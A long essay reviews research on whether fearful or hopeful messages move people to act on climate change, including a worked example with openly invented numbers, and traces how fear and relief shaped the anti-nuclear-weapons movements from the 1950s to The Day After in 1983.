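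The videos that combined beauty and damage were more poignant, and people who found a video poignant were more inclined to share it. Yet compared with single-mood videos, the combined videos did not increase people's intention to share them or their support for environmental policy. Here too, there was an indirect effect but no difference in the outcome. Seeing the beauty first did not make the damage sadder or more frightening. The experiment only partly tests Nabi's idea, since a beautiful reef may inspire awe without giving anyone a reason to think that people can save it.

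Troy and colleagues' blog posts come closer to the question about endings, because their combined post followed the dark future with a bright one. It left readers less afraid and more hopeful than the dark post alone did, as the theory of emotional flow would predict, but also less willing to act (d of about 0.3). This last difference may be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a message works because people's feelings moved in the intended order. They did not test a post that began with the bright future, so they could not tell whether the order mattered.

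A hopeful ending doesn't always calm people. In *Go With The Flow*, Noland (2025) used an advertisement about melanoma, a skin cancer, that moved from humour to sadness. Some viewers saw it stop there, some saw a neutral ending and some saw a hopeful one. The hopeful ending left people more aroused than either alternative, and arousal was linked to how risky they thought the disease was. In Morris and colleagues' bee story, by contrast, the optimistic ending was the less intense one. One advantage of Noland's design is that it can separate the effect of hope from the effect of having any ending at all.

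In a 2024 experiment, published in Dutch, a climate scientist used fearful language either with or without recommending a specific action. Readers felt more able to act only when she recommended one, and those readers also had stronger intentions to behave in environmentally friendly ways. Her fearful language did not damage her credibility as long as it came with the recommendation.

Most of these findings come from one experiment each and may not replicate. FORRT's *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, an entry in a public record of replications, describes a 2018 study which found that frightening and funny messages about climate change affected people's intentions or their sense of risk. Three years later, researchers used the same messages, questions and design with similar participants and did not find those average effects. They did find again that humour changed perceived risk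 only for people under 22.

The evidence for putting fear first is thin. One experiment on vaccination supports it directly, but only for people who already care about the issue. Campaigners with both a frightening fact and a workable solution have some reason to begin with the fact, if only because a solution is hard to follow before people know the problem, but they have much better reason to worry about whether the solution is convincing.

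### Adding up what an ending does

A hopeful ending can change willingness to act along two paths. It can make the danger seem smaller, which usually lowers willingness, and it can make action seem more effective, which raises it. The net effect is the sum of the two:

change in willingness = (change in perceived danger × weight of danger) + (change in efficacy × weight of efficacy)

Each weight is the amount by which willingness changes when perceived danger or efficacy rises by one point. Suppose each weight is 0.4. The two cases below and all their numbers are invented.

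A hypothetical group of readers, like Tom, are frightened of climate change but think politicians throw letters away. The warning they read ends with the news that the last vote on closing coal plants was won because of voters' letters. Some find this comforting, and perceived danger falls by half a point, but their belief that letters work rises by 1.5 points.

Another group of readers, like Maria, are just as frightened but already confident that letters work. Their warning ends with engineers building machines to take carbon out of the air. Their perceived danger falls by 1.5 points, but their belief in letters doesn't change because the ending isn't about letters.

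| Invented case | Through perceived danger | Through efficacy | Net change in willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers like Tom, who learn that letters worked | −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2 | +1.5 × 0.4 = +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Readers like Maria, who learn about the machines | −1.5 × 0.4 = −0.6 | 0 × 0.4 = 0 | −0.6 |

Both endings are hopeful in the everyday sense, but one makes readers more willing to write and the other makes them less willing.

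An ending's effect also depends on the audience. If readers like Maria had learned about the successful letters, their efficacy ratings could not have risen much, since they were already at the maximum. The ending would have comforted them slightly without encouraging them, for a net change of −0.2. An experimenter who tested it on both groups together might find almost no average effect and conclude that endings don't matter.

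If Witte is right that threat and efficacy multiply, the weight of each would depend on the level of the other. Making the danger seem smaller would do little harm among people who see no way to respond, and the most harm among people like Maria. Telling people about an effective action would also achieve more if they still thought the danger was great, which is a reason not to combine it with reassurance.

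The bee experiments give rough estimates of how an ending affects two influences on willingness to act. The optimistic ending left people with a sense of danger about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than the pessimistic one did. In the national sample, it made no difference to whether people thought their own actions mattered. Together, these results suggest that the optimistic ending should make people less willing to act, but Morris and colleagues did not measure willingness, so this is still a prediction. It also applies only to an ending that gave people nothing to do.

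A hopeful ending doesn't have to lower perceived danger. If Feinberg and Willer are right, people who would otherwise deny the problem take it more seriously once they hear about solutions. For them, a hopeful ending would raise willingness to act through both perceived danger and hope. These people are probably a minority of any campaign's supporters but may be a large part of the public it still has to persuade.

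In a 2021 experiment with members of Canadian environmental organisations, negative messages such as "code red for humanity" could be less mobilising than positive ones, even when people then had a chance to do something concrete and effective. Members of such groups hardly need convincing that climate change is dangerous, so another warning adds little, and it may make them wonder whether their efforts are achieving anything. Campaigners would therefore benefit from finding out, before writing the ending, whether their readers doubt the danger or their own ability to do anything about it.

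## What people say afterwards and what they do

The bee experiments measured what people believed after a hopeful or gloomy ending, but not whether they acted on it. A message can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as happened in one of the largest experiments on climate messages, which asked people for their opinions and then offered them a tedious task.

### Eleven messages in 63 countries

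*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven ways of getting people to care about climate change and act on it. The organisers chose them from 36 proposals sent in by behavioural scientists from many countries. Between July 2022 and July 2023, 83,927 people completed the study. The analysis covers the 59,440 who passed two attention checks and correctly did a practice round of the final task.

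Each participant received one of the eleven interventions or, in the control group, a passage from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*.

| Intervention | What participants read or did |
|---|---|
| Gloomy message | Rated their feelings about climate change, read about its horrors, then rated their feelings again |
| Closeness | Read about recent disasters in their region and wrote about how climate change would affect their community |
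| Letter to a child | Wrote to a child who would read the letter as an adult, describing their efforts to protect the planet |
| Letter from 2030 | Imagined themselves in 2030 and wrote to their present self |
| Successful campaigns | Read about protests that had changed policy and about the recovery of the ozone layer |
| Working together | Read a flyer inviting them to join their fellow citizens, then answered 15 questions about it |
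| Changing habits | Read that more and more people are worried and taking action |
| Other people's concern | Guessed how many people in their country call climate change an emergency, then saw the real figure |
| Scientific consensus | Read that 99% of climate scientists agree that warming is happening, mainly because of humans |
| Way of life | Read that climate change threatens their nation's way of life and that protecting nature is patriotic |
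| Loyalty and purity | Read that clean energy is their nation's solution and keeps air, water and land pure |

The gloomy message told people who worried about polar bears and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Vlasceanu and her colleague Jay Van Bavel called this style "doom and gloom" in Scientific American's *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here’s How to Stimulate Climate Action*, and gave Wallace-Wells's writing as the classic example. But the message described the terrors only as possible, so it was closer to a warning that doesn't go on to say what can be done than to a message that it is too late.

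Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, both from 0 to 100. They also said whether they would share a social media post about how much eating less meat and dairy could cut emissions from food.

The last task took more effort. Participants could search pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and could stop at any time without penalty. For each page a participant finished, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree. The researchers told everyone that planting trees is one of the best ways to fight climate change. The project paid for 333,333 trees.

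| Outcome | Effect of the gloomy message | Best result for any message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | No clear effect | Closeness, +2.3% |
| Support for climate policy | No clear effect overall | Letter to a child, +2.6% |
| Willingness to share the post | +12.1% | The gloomy message |
| Trees planted | Fewer than the control group | No message beat the control group |

The gloomy message increased sharing the most, with a likely range of 9.8% to 14.6%, but made people do less of the only task that took real effort. It also lowered support for climate policy among people who were already sceptical or unsure about climate change. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from 51,224 people in the same project and found a similar drop in policy support among conservatives. The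 gloomy message reduced tree planting among both liberals and conservatives.

Overall, the interventions did not discourage most people from doing the task. In the control group, 53.1% finished all eight pages, compared with 50.7% of the whole sample.

### Why gloom might spread the word but reduce effort

Sharing a post takes a few seconds and lets a frightened person tell others that something is wrong. It may also seem more useful, since hundreds of people might see the post. Finishing a page of numbers gets one tree planted, but it takes longer and nobody else sees it.

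Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that this kind of solitary effort may seem futile once people read how enormous the danger is. They estimate that eight fully grown trees would absorb only about 240 kg of carbon dioxide a year, or 3% of the emissions from one American home's energy use.

Planting a tree is, if anything, more useful when warming does more harm, because preventing a little warming then prevents more harm. But people may judge their contribution by how much of the problem it solves, and the gloomy message makes the problem look bigger.

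This explanation is plausible, but at least one other fits the results about as well. Three other interventions also clearly reduced tree planting: closeness, the letter to a child and working together. The last two hardly dwell on the size of the danger, but all four took a long time. People in the control group had to spend only ten seconds reading Dickens, while the letter writers were encouraged to write at least 100 words. Someone who expected a 15-minute survey may have had little patience left for looking through numbers, especially as the tree task always came last.

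When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time people spent on each intervention, some interventions still reduced tree planting, but five appeared to increase it, including those about scientific consensus and about loyalty and purity. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues found that people who spent longer on the gloomy message planted fewer trees. Neither analysis is conclusive, because people chose how long to spend, and slow readers may differ from fast readers in other ways.

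*Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries* gives another reason to doubt that despair was responsible. It covers only the 5,167 people who received the gloomy message. The message made them more angry, anxious, depressed, afraid and guilty, and those who felt these emotions more strongly afterwards did more for the climate on every measure. Indifference predicted inaction better than helplessness did. These are only correlations, and existing concern about the climate could explain them.

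Van Bavel and the psychologist Dominic Packer nevertheless concluded in *How to talk about climate change and the problem with doomerism* (Resilience, 2024) that critics are right to worry that gloom can demoralise the public into inaction. The tournament is weak evidence for this, because it showed that people did less tedious work after a gloomy message than after a short passage from Dickens, but not that they had lost hope.

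A few changes to the experiment would help to separate the explanations:

- Give the control group an equally long and demanding exercise about something else. If tree planting still falls after the gloomy message, time is not the whole explanation.
- Let some people do the same tedious task for a charity that has nothing to do with the climate. Tired people should do less for either cause, while people who think trees are futile should do less only for trees.
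- Ask a random half of participants about sharing before the tree task and the other half afterwards. If offering to share a post makes people feel they have done their bit, those asked about it first should plant fewer trees.
- Tell some people that their trees will be part of a forest planted by thousands of others. This should help if the problem is that working alone seems pointless.

The third possibility already looks less likely, because people who were willing to share the post planted more trees, whichever message they had received. But again, people who care about the climate may both plant more trees and be more willing to share the post.

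### Belief without action, and action without belief

The tournament also gives a reason not to treat belief as a stand-in for action. In the control group, Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues found that liberals rated their belief in climate change at 80.7 on average and conservatives at 74.2, but the two groups planted nearly the same number of trees (5.02 and 5.09). Conservatives may have had other reasons to plant trees, such as wanting to protect nature.

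Changing people's beliefs did not reliably change their effort either. The closeness intervention raised belief the most and reduced tree planting. Vlasceanu and colleagues describe a related study in which academics and members of the public tried to predict the American results. The academics were better at predicting changes in belief and policy support, but neither group could accurately predict what people would do.

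Most research on messages still relies on what people say. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a review of messages that present environmental damage as a threat to health, found 24 studies with outcomes related to behaviour. Only ten measured actual behaviour, and the rest asked about intentions.

### Larger comparisons since 2024

The American experiment in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* compared 17 interventions among 7,624 adults who believed in climate change. Asking people to imagine themselves living through a bad future that action could have prevented raised their intentions to act the most, and also made them more afraid and angry. Imagining a good future did not reliably raise intentions. Troy and colleagues found something similar with their optimistic blog post.

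Telling people which actions cut emissions most made them think those actions would have more impact if many people took them, but it did not strengthen their intentions to act. Facts about effectiveness may therefore not be enough. One explanation is that the question was about what many people could achieve. A reader can learn that flying less would make a big difference if everyone did it and still doubt that everyone will.

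The letter to a child ranked second for intentions in this experiment, although a very similar letter had reduced tree planting in the 63-country tournament. The two experiments differed in many ways, so the letter may not have had opposite effects on the same people. But a campaigner who had seen only one result would have wrongly predicted the other. The researchers had also planned to check people's stated intentions by recording whether they clicked through to real petitions, but a programming error lost some of the data.

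*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026) tested the ten most-cited kinds of climate message on 13,544 Americans and found a similar gap between attitudes and action. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. According to ScienceUpFirst, one of the most successful messages described the scientific consensus and warned about fake debates meant to undermine it, and another was about keeping American land pure.

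So far, then, messages had moved opinions a little and costly behaviour hardly at all. One reason may be that researchers kept asking for things a person does alone. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, made this criticism of the tree-planting task and measured advocacy instead. They tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans and then gave them chances to act in three areas:

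- public advocacy, such as joining a climate group or committing to attend a demonstration
- political advocacy, such as writing a letter to their representative, which the researchers delivered
- financial advocacy, such as donating.

The most consistently effective intervention combined collective efficacy with the emotional rewards of taking part. It told people how the Sunrise Movement, an American group of climate activists, had helped win the Inflation Reduction Act. It also told them that taking action could make them happier and bring them closer to others, and asked them to write about such experiences. The intervention increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points.

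It did better overall than interventions that appealed to other emotions, including one about Americans' growing anger over climate inaction, one about their shared guilt for past emissions, and a set of stories that mixed anger with hope. It also fits Page and colleagues' finding that people donated more after watching Annie's march lead to a climate law.

This is the best evidence so far that a hopeful message can increase political action. The message told people that others like them had won something and that joining in feels good, not that emissions were falling or that things would turn out fine. Because the experiment combined these two claims with a writing exercise, it can't show how much each part contributed. The claim about happiness isn't really about hope, because a person could enjoy a march without expecting it to achieve anything.

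Messages about loss can also work. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) emphasises positive messages in its headline, but another of the most effective interventions described pollution as tainting America's sacred landscapes and urged people to fight it "before it is too late". This appeal to purity also worked among Republicans.

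Some of the actions Goldwert and colleagues counted, such as committing to attend a demonstration, were also only promises.

Comparing this result with the tournament suggests that a message works best when it matches the action on offer. The tournament's intervention about successful campaigns told people to "come together and demand systemic change". It raised support for climate policy among both liberals and conservatives, but it did not increase tree planting overall and reduced it among conservatives. Reading that protests change laws gives people little reason to sit alone picking out numbers, though they might have been more willing to write to their representatives.

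### How long the effects last

Vlasceanu and colleagues measured their outcomes in the same survey, straight after the message. The 12.1% increase in sharing therefore describes what people were willing to do within minutes of being frightened. The effect could fade within hours, or people could become more worried as they talk about what they read. The same is true of the intentions in the 2025 experiment.

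Kube and colleagues followed people for four weeks, but they looked at who accepted good news most readily and did not test whether a hopeful message had a lasting effect.

Researchers have had some success with longer programmes that don't rely mainly on fear or hope. In *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment*, people used an app to record what they did about the climate. Those who also received moral arguments for acting recorded civic and political actions at a 34% higher rate than the control group. The practical difference was smaller than this suggests, since they recorded at least one such action on an average of 18 of the 56 days, compared with 16 in the control group. Many of these actions were also small, such as looking for information or talking to someone about climate change.

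Activity in the app rose over the eight weeks, so people did not seem to tire of the subject. The researchers thought users might have been learning from the app. People might also get used to alarming arguments faster than to moral ones.

For *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators*, Castiglione, Brick and colleagues (2026) taught a six-week course on climate action to 31 university students in the Netherlands and compared them with 27 others. They recorded what the students did over two-week periods before the course, after it and three months later. The course increased advocacy, activism and civic participation. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had so few students. Its lessons and activities also gave people far more help than a warning can.

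This evidence does not show whether repeated alarm dulls the response. In the tournament, each person received one message once. A second warning might strengthen the effect of the first, or people might start to ignore warnings because the disaster has not reached them. Researchers could send some people a frightening message every week for several months, send others the same message only at the end, and then give both groups the same chance to act. Adding a workable action to half of the messages would also show whether people tire of the alarm itself or of hearing it when they can do nothing about it.

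Most participants in these experiments had heard about climate change for years, and average belief in the tournament was already 85.7 out of 100. The experiments therefore measured the effect of one more message on people who had already heard many. A first warning about an unfamiliar danger could have a much larger effect.

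## Fear and relief in the campaigns against nuclear weapons

Most experiments on climate messages end within minutes. The campaigns against nuclear weapons lasted decades, so their history shows how a movement grows and shrinks as the news changes, although without a control group it is hard to be sure what caused those changes. Two episodes seem to support opposite conclusions. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned most nuclear tests, Americans felt relieved, and the movement that had demanded the ban fell apart. In the 1980s, activists in a new movement began to suspect that their terrifying speeches were paralysing the people they wanted to recruit.

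### A film that worried the cabinet

Americans had much to fear from nuclear weapons in the 1950s. The United States and the Soviet Union built hydrogen bombs and missiles to carry them, and testing the bombs spread radioactive fallout. The historian Paul Boyer recounts in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) that radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955 and that strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, began to show up in wheat and milk in 1959.

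In December 1959, President Eisenhower's cabinet discussed *On the Beach*, a film that ends with a banner saying there is still time. Its characters are Australians who have outlived a nuclear war but know that the radiation will kill them, and they choose suicide instead. Leo Hoegh, the head of civil defence, complained that the film produced "a feeling of utter hopelessness" and so undermined his efforts to get people to prepare for an attack. Officials at the State Department and the government's information agency worried that its emotional appeal for banning nuclear weapons might lead audiences to want "radical solutions". They also found the suicides unbelievable, because they thought people would do everything they could to save themselves.

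It is consistent to worry that a film will make people both hopeless and eager for radical change, because people can lose hope of surviving a nuclear war but still hope to prevent one. Someone who decides that a shelter in the garden won't save her has less reason to build it and more reason to campaign against the bomb. Hoegh was really complaining that the film discredited the response he recommended. One therefore has to ask what people still hope to achieve after seeing a message, as well as whether they have hope.

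### From euphoria to silence

The most important group campaigning against nuclear tests was SANE, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, which peace activists started in 1957. Its advertisements were alarming. One, captioned "Dr. Spock Is Worried," showed the famous baby doctor Benjamin Spock frowning at a young girl. By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt to testing.

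The US Senate ratified the Partial Test Ban Treaty in September 1963. The treaty still allowed underground tests, but many people saw it as the first step toward freeing the world from the nuclear threat. I. F. Stone, a journalist not known for enthusiasm, wrote, "Peace has broken out, and hope leaps up again."

Public interest then faded surprisingly fast. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, disbanded after only 25 turned up in spring 1964. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16% did.

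The weapons remained, and the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, although the temporary halt during the earlier period makes the increase look larger. Some of the new tests involved bombs fifty times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The arms-control specialist Bernard Feld concluded that the treaty might have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster".

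This looks like the complacency path on a national scale, and Boyer thinks it was part of what happened. The test ban and later treaties gave an impression of progress even when they did little to limit the weapons. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers, but the Americans were already fitting missiles with several warheads each, up to sixteen in some cases. One disillusioned former government adviser called such diplomacy "cosmetics".

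People also had fewer reminders of the danger. The explosions were now underground, the government talked less about civil defence, and novelists and film-makers lost interest. As the psychiatrist Jerome Frank put it in 1967, nuclear missiles "cannot be seen, felt, tasted, or smelled". People can stop thinking about a danger without anyone reassuring them that it has shrunk. In 1970, two sociologists tried to make the danger vivid again by showing students a documentary about the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The students were more opposed to nuclear war immediately afterwards, but Boyer wonders how long this lasted. He compares them to drivers who slow down after passing a terrible accident and speed up again a few miles later.

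Meanwhile, officials were promoting the benefits of nuclear energy. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, predicted cheap power, medical wonders and abundant food. In a 1967 speech he asked whether we need fear our nuclear future, and answered no without mentioning weapons. Boyer suspects that pleasant images of the atom crowded out the frightening ones, even though cheap electricity would not make a war less likely.

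The theory of deterrence was more directly comforting. In 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained that neither side would attack first if it knew the other could still destroy it in return. On this view, large arsenals were a reason to feel safer. Nuclear strategy had also become the business of a small group of experts who used computer simulations, secret data and many acronyms. That probably discouraged potential activists too, because people who could not follow the argument might still be afraid but would doubt that they had anything useful to say.

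Boyer's last explanation is the Vietnam War and the young radicals of the New Left. In a 1969 poll of Americans on the two or three most important problems facing the nation, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% mentioned the danger of nuclear war. At a SANE board meeting in July 1966, nuclear disarmament was item nine on an agenda otherwise about Vietnam and related matters. The board agreed that disarmament still needed attention, but decided to concentrate on Vietnam until the war ended.

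Many students had already lost patience with SANE, which excluded communists and relied on famous names and access to politicians. They preferred the marches and sit-ins of the civil rights movement. Their organisers in poor neighbourhoods found that residents cared much more about garbage collection than about the arms race. The New Left also assumed that the government was rational enough to avoid nuclear war, and expected it to fight smaller wars instead. This assumption was a kind of reassurance too, even though the New Left deeply distrusted the government.

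### How much did reassurance explain?

The fall from 64% to 16% may not reflect complacency. The pollsters asked for the most urgent problem, so fewer people might have named nuclear war because something else had become more pressing, even if they feared it as much as before. Two polls six years apart also can't show when the change happened or whether the treaty caused it.

Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that campaigned for arms control, noticed the new mood in January 1964. The Student Peace Union disbanded that spring. Both came before the major escalation in Vietnam in February 1965, so the war can't be the whole explanation. But it played some part even then, since a student disarmament group at the University of Wisconsin dropped the nuclear issue in the autumn of 1963 to organise a protest about Vietnam.

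Some of the relief was also justified. Boyer concedes that it had "a certain rational basis", because the danger depends on how likely a war is as well as on how many weapons each side has. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that the chance of war fell from 2% a year during the crises of the early 1960s to 1% afterwards, while larger arsenals raised the number of people a war would kill from 100 million to 150 million. The expected number of deaths would fall from 2 million a year to 1.5 million. A sensible person could therefore have worried less in 1965 than in 1962, but 1.5 million expected deaths a year would still be an excellent reason to campaign.

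The movement had also won part of what it wanted. Fallout was the most immediate threat in its campaign, and the treaty dealt with much of it by moving American and Soviet tests underground. A parent who had joined to keep strontium-90 out of her children's milk could leave without being complacent. SANE's problem was that it also wanted to end the arms race, whose dangers felt less immediate.

Relief therefore probably explains why the movement collapsed so quickly better than it explains why so little campaigning followed for so long. By the late 1960s, people who might have campaigned against the bomb had the Vietnam War to oppose and few reminders of the nuclear danger. This history is a reason for campaigners to say what remains to be done when they announce a victory, but it doesn't show that the movement should have greeted the treaty with gloom.

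### Bombing runs and psychic numbing

The movement revived at the end of the 1970s. In 1978 Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician, relaunched Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group against nuclear weapons. In town after town, she described what would happen if a nuclear warhead exploded there. Insiders called her talks "bombing runs". Thousands of activists traced their involvement to one of these speeches, and every week hundreds of them tried to give the speech themselves.

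By 1984, Jane Wales, the group's executive director, thought the time for bombing runs had passed. She said she realized this when someone interrupted one to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?"

Peter Sandman, a journalism professor and antinuclear activist, and JoAnn Valenti developed the case against these speeches in *Scared stiff* (1986), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They relied on Lifton's idea of psychic numbing. Lifton had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima and concluded that they had carried on by shutting off their feelings. He thought Americans living with the possibility of nuclear war did something similar. People can accept their own deaths partly because they expect to live on through their children and their work, but a war that ended history would take away that comfort.

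Sandman and Valenti believed that most inactive Americans were in this state and that frightening them further would make it worse. They compared the audience to people in a house fire. Graphic pictures of burning homes may persuade someone in a safe house to buy a smoke alarm, but they don't help someone whose house is already on fire. If that person is denying the fire, the pictures may only strengthen the denial.

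Sandman and Valenti knew that psychologists were finding that more frightening messages usually persuade people more. They replied that these studies mostly covered subjects like brushing teeth or wearing seat belts, which the people tested cared too little about. For good ethical reasons, hardly any researchers had tried to frighten people who were already terrified. Sandman and Valenti therefore called it a wager when they claimed that bombing runs would energise committed activists and wake up people who weren't paying attention, but would make things worse for people who were already terrified or numb.

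Sandman was just as open about this in an interview in *Nukes, the Freeze, and Public Opinion* (Jones, 1984). He said that to test his ideas properly he would have to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong, and that he wasn't really doing that.

Such a test would be difficult because numb people look much like people who don't care. Sandman's main evidence was that people's beliefs did not match how they lived. He estimated from polls that at least half of Americans expected to die in a nuclear war, yet they went on saving for their children's college education. But his estimate combined answers to separate questions about whether a war was likely and whether people would survive one. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) pooled polls on the first question and found that an average of about 40% thought nuclear war likely or inevitable in 1982, the highest figure of the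 decade. The polls' wording varied a great deal, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that many people who saved for college were not expecting a war.

There is better evidence that people avoided the subject. In a 1981 poll that Powell describes, 47% said they were concerned about nuclear war but tried to put it out of their minds, while 18% said they frequently thought and worried about it. Witte's model predicts this kind of avoidance. In a California thesis, *The possibility of nuclear war*, people who were more distressed about the threat also reported more efforts to escape or avoid it. Still, people who tell a pollster that they try not to think about nuclear war know that it worries them. They may have sensibly decided that brooding won't help, which is much milder than what Lifton described.

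Boyer also objects that numbing can't explain why activism came and went. Nuclear weapons existed throughout the period, but people marched against them in 1960 and mostly ignored them in 1970, so something else must have changed. He does not reject Lifton's idea, but thinks the politics and culture of the time can either encourage numbing or work against it.

It is also possible that inaction needs no special explanation. *People's reactions to nuclear war*, a review of the research, argues that people responded to the nuclear threat much as they respond to other political issues. Most citizens do little about most problems, including ones they consider serious. Activists seemed to differ in thinking about the issue more and believing they could influence politics.

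Both explanations suggest that campaigners should show people how they can make a difference, but they differ on whether fear helps. If most people are numb, a frightening speech will make them harder to reach, but if they are busy with other things, it may be the only way to get their attention. The listener who interrupted the bombing run doesn't sound numb, having accepted the warning and wanted to hear what people could do about it.

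### Anger, love, hope and action

Sandman and Valenti called their alternative "reassurance", by which they meant messages that make people less afraid, so that they no longer need to shut out their feelings. They explicitly ruled out "empty promises that everything will be all right". Most of what they recommended would count as a hope message, because it told people that they could help to prevent a war.

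They proposed four remedies for numbness, beginning with anger. They argued that guilt and depression turn people inward, while anger directs their attention to whoever is responsible. A study of peace activists in the early 1960s had found that their most characteristic emotions were fear and anger, often intense. This finding supports the case for anger but doesn't fit so well with the advice to reduce fear.

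Love could help too, because people will fight to protect someone as well as to oppose something. Sandman and Valenti cited a 1960s experiment in which strong warnings won more support for community fallout shelters when they described a threat to people's families rather than to the individual. This appeal to love still relied on frightening people, which again suggests that fear can be useful.

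Their idea of hope included confidence in the proposed solution and in one's own contribution to it. They thought the movement had become very good at describing the end of the world, but had barely started to describe a believable world without nuclear weapons. They also thought people needed smaller goals that they could reach sooner.

The most original part of the advice was about action. Sandman thought that people often act first, then become concerned and learn about the problem, although the usual assumption is the reverse. Petition organisers had noticed that people were more willing to read a leaflet after signing than before, perhaps because they now wanted reasons for what they had done. He and Valenti therefore recommended starting with an easy, public action that feels effective, and following it with information and a slightly larger request. They warned that a success too small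 compared with the nuclear threat wouldn't give anyone hope.

This advice is sensible, but it is based on organisers' experience and on studies of people who were already active. It could be right about what recruits people even if the theory of numbness is wrong.

### Activists who expected a war

As Sandman and Valenti report, Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw found in 1983 that antinuclear activists considered nuclear war more likely than the general public did and worried about it more. The activists were also more likely to think that it could be prevented and that ordinary citizens would make the difference. They blamed governments for the danger but believed that citizens had a moral duty to work against it.

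The activists combined a high estimate of the danger with a high estimate of what people could do, much like the climate survey's respondents who held both constructive hope and constructive doubt. They were not the calmer group, as we would expect if fear paralysed people, nor did they think war less likely, as we would expect if people needed optimism about the danger. As with the climate marchers, though, some activists may have become confident only after they joined.

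Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman drew a similar distinction in a study of American high-school seniors between 1975 and 1984. According to Powell, they separated nuclear concern, meaning frequent worry about nuclear war, from nuclear despair, the belief that humanity will probably be annihilated. The two were uncorrelated. Concerned students were more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics, while despairing students were less so. But despairing students also felt worthless and dissatisfied with their lives more often, so they may have been generally unhappy people who would have avoided politics anyway.

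The nuclear freeze campaign drew mass support by giving worried people a goal they believed in. It called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982, over a million people marched to Central Park in New York. That year, 11 million Americans voted for the freeze in referendums. According to Sandman, many of these voters were conservatives.

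By late 1983, the Senate had rejected a freeze resolution and the freeze campaign was already declining. Sandman and Valenti thought the campaign had attracted millions because it offered credible hope. By 1985, they wrote, many of those people could no longer base their hope on the freeze, so some turned to other approaches and others gave up.

Public fear of nuclear war outlasted the campaign, which fits Sandman and Valenti's explanation better than the idea that people left because they were less afraid. The share who considered nuclear war likely peaked in 1982 but was only about one percentage point lower in 1983. In another series of polls, the share who worried "a lot" rose from 51% in June 1983 to 60% in December, and nearly eight in ten people were still at least a little worried at the end of 1985. But there were also new political events in those years, and polls of the general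 public can't show why individual activists left.

### A hundred million viewers

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film in which Soviet missiles hit Kansas. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million. In the film, the survivors get radiation sickness, the hospitals can't cope, and one of the main characters collapses in the ruins of his home. A closing text said that a real attack would probably be worse, and expressed the hope that people and their leaders would "find the means to avert the fateful day", without saying what those means were.

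The film was very close to a warning with no recommended action, and people across the political spectrum predicted that it would make viewers despair. Antinuclear groups tried to give viewers something to do by buying advertisements for a telephone line, 800-NUCLEAR, that advised callers on writing to Congress and joining a freeze group. In a discussion straight after the film, the presenter Ted Koppel twice asked the secretary of state, George Shultz, whether citizens could do anything, and Shultz suggested that they support President Reagan's policies.

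The largest immediate study, *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), found no new wave of activism. Researchers telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the broadcast that evening, and looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The film did not transform people's views on nuclear war or armaments. The one surprise was that it helped Reagan, which the researchers attributed to people rallying round the flag.

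Fear may persuade people that something must be done without telling them what. Someone who had just watched a nuclear attack on Kansas in *The Day After* might want a treaty or a stronger deterrent. Reagan's staff had prepared talking points for officials and friendly columnists before the broadcast, so viewers who wanted a response could easily find the president's.

Reagan watched the film at Camp David and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Powell argues that the film began to change Reagan's views, and that this change was evident years later when he negotiated with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev to eliminate intermediate-range nuclear weapons in Europe. If Powell is right, the film's effect on Reagan may have mattered more than its effect on the rest of its audience.

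Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards, and found larger effects. People felt less able to do anything about nuclear war, thought they were less likely to survive one and had less desire to survive. But they were also more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

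This result is a problem for the view that people must feel capable before they will act, and for the idea that depressing messages paralyse people. The film may have increased fear by more than enough to make up for the loss of efficacy. It may also be that few people acted on these intentions, which would explain why there was no new crusade.

The two studies also made different comparisons. Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the same changes in people who had not seen the film, and thought the long controversy around it was partly responsible. If so, the controversy had already affected people by the evening of the broadcast, and a survey taken a few hours earlier would miss some of that effect. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would also miss any effect that both groups shared. Starting two weeks earlier avoids some of this problem, but other news from those weeks could have changed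 people's answers.

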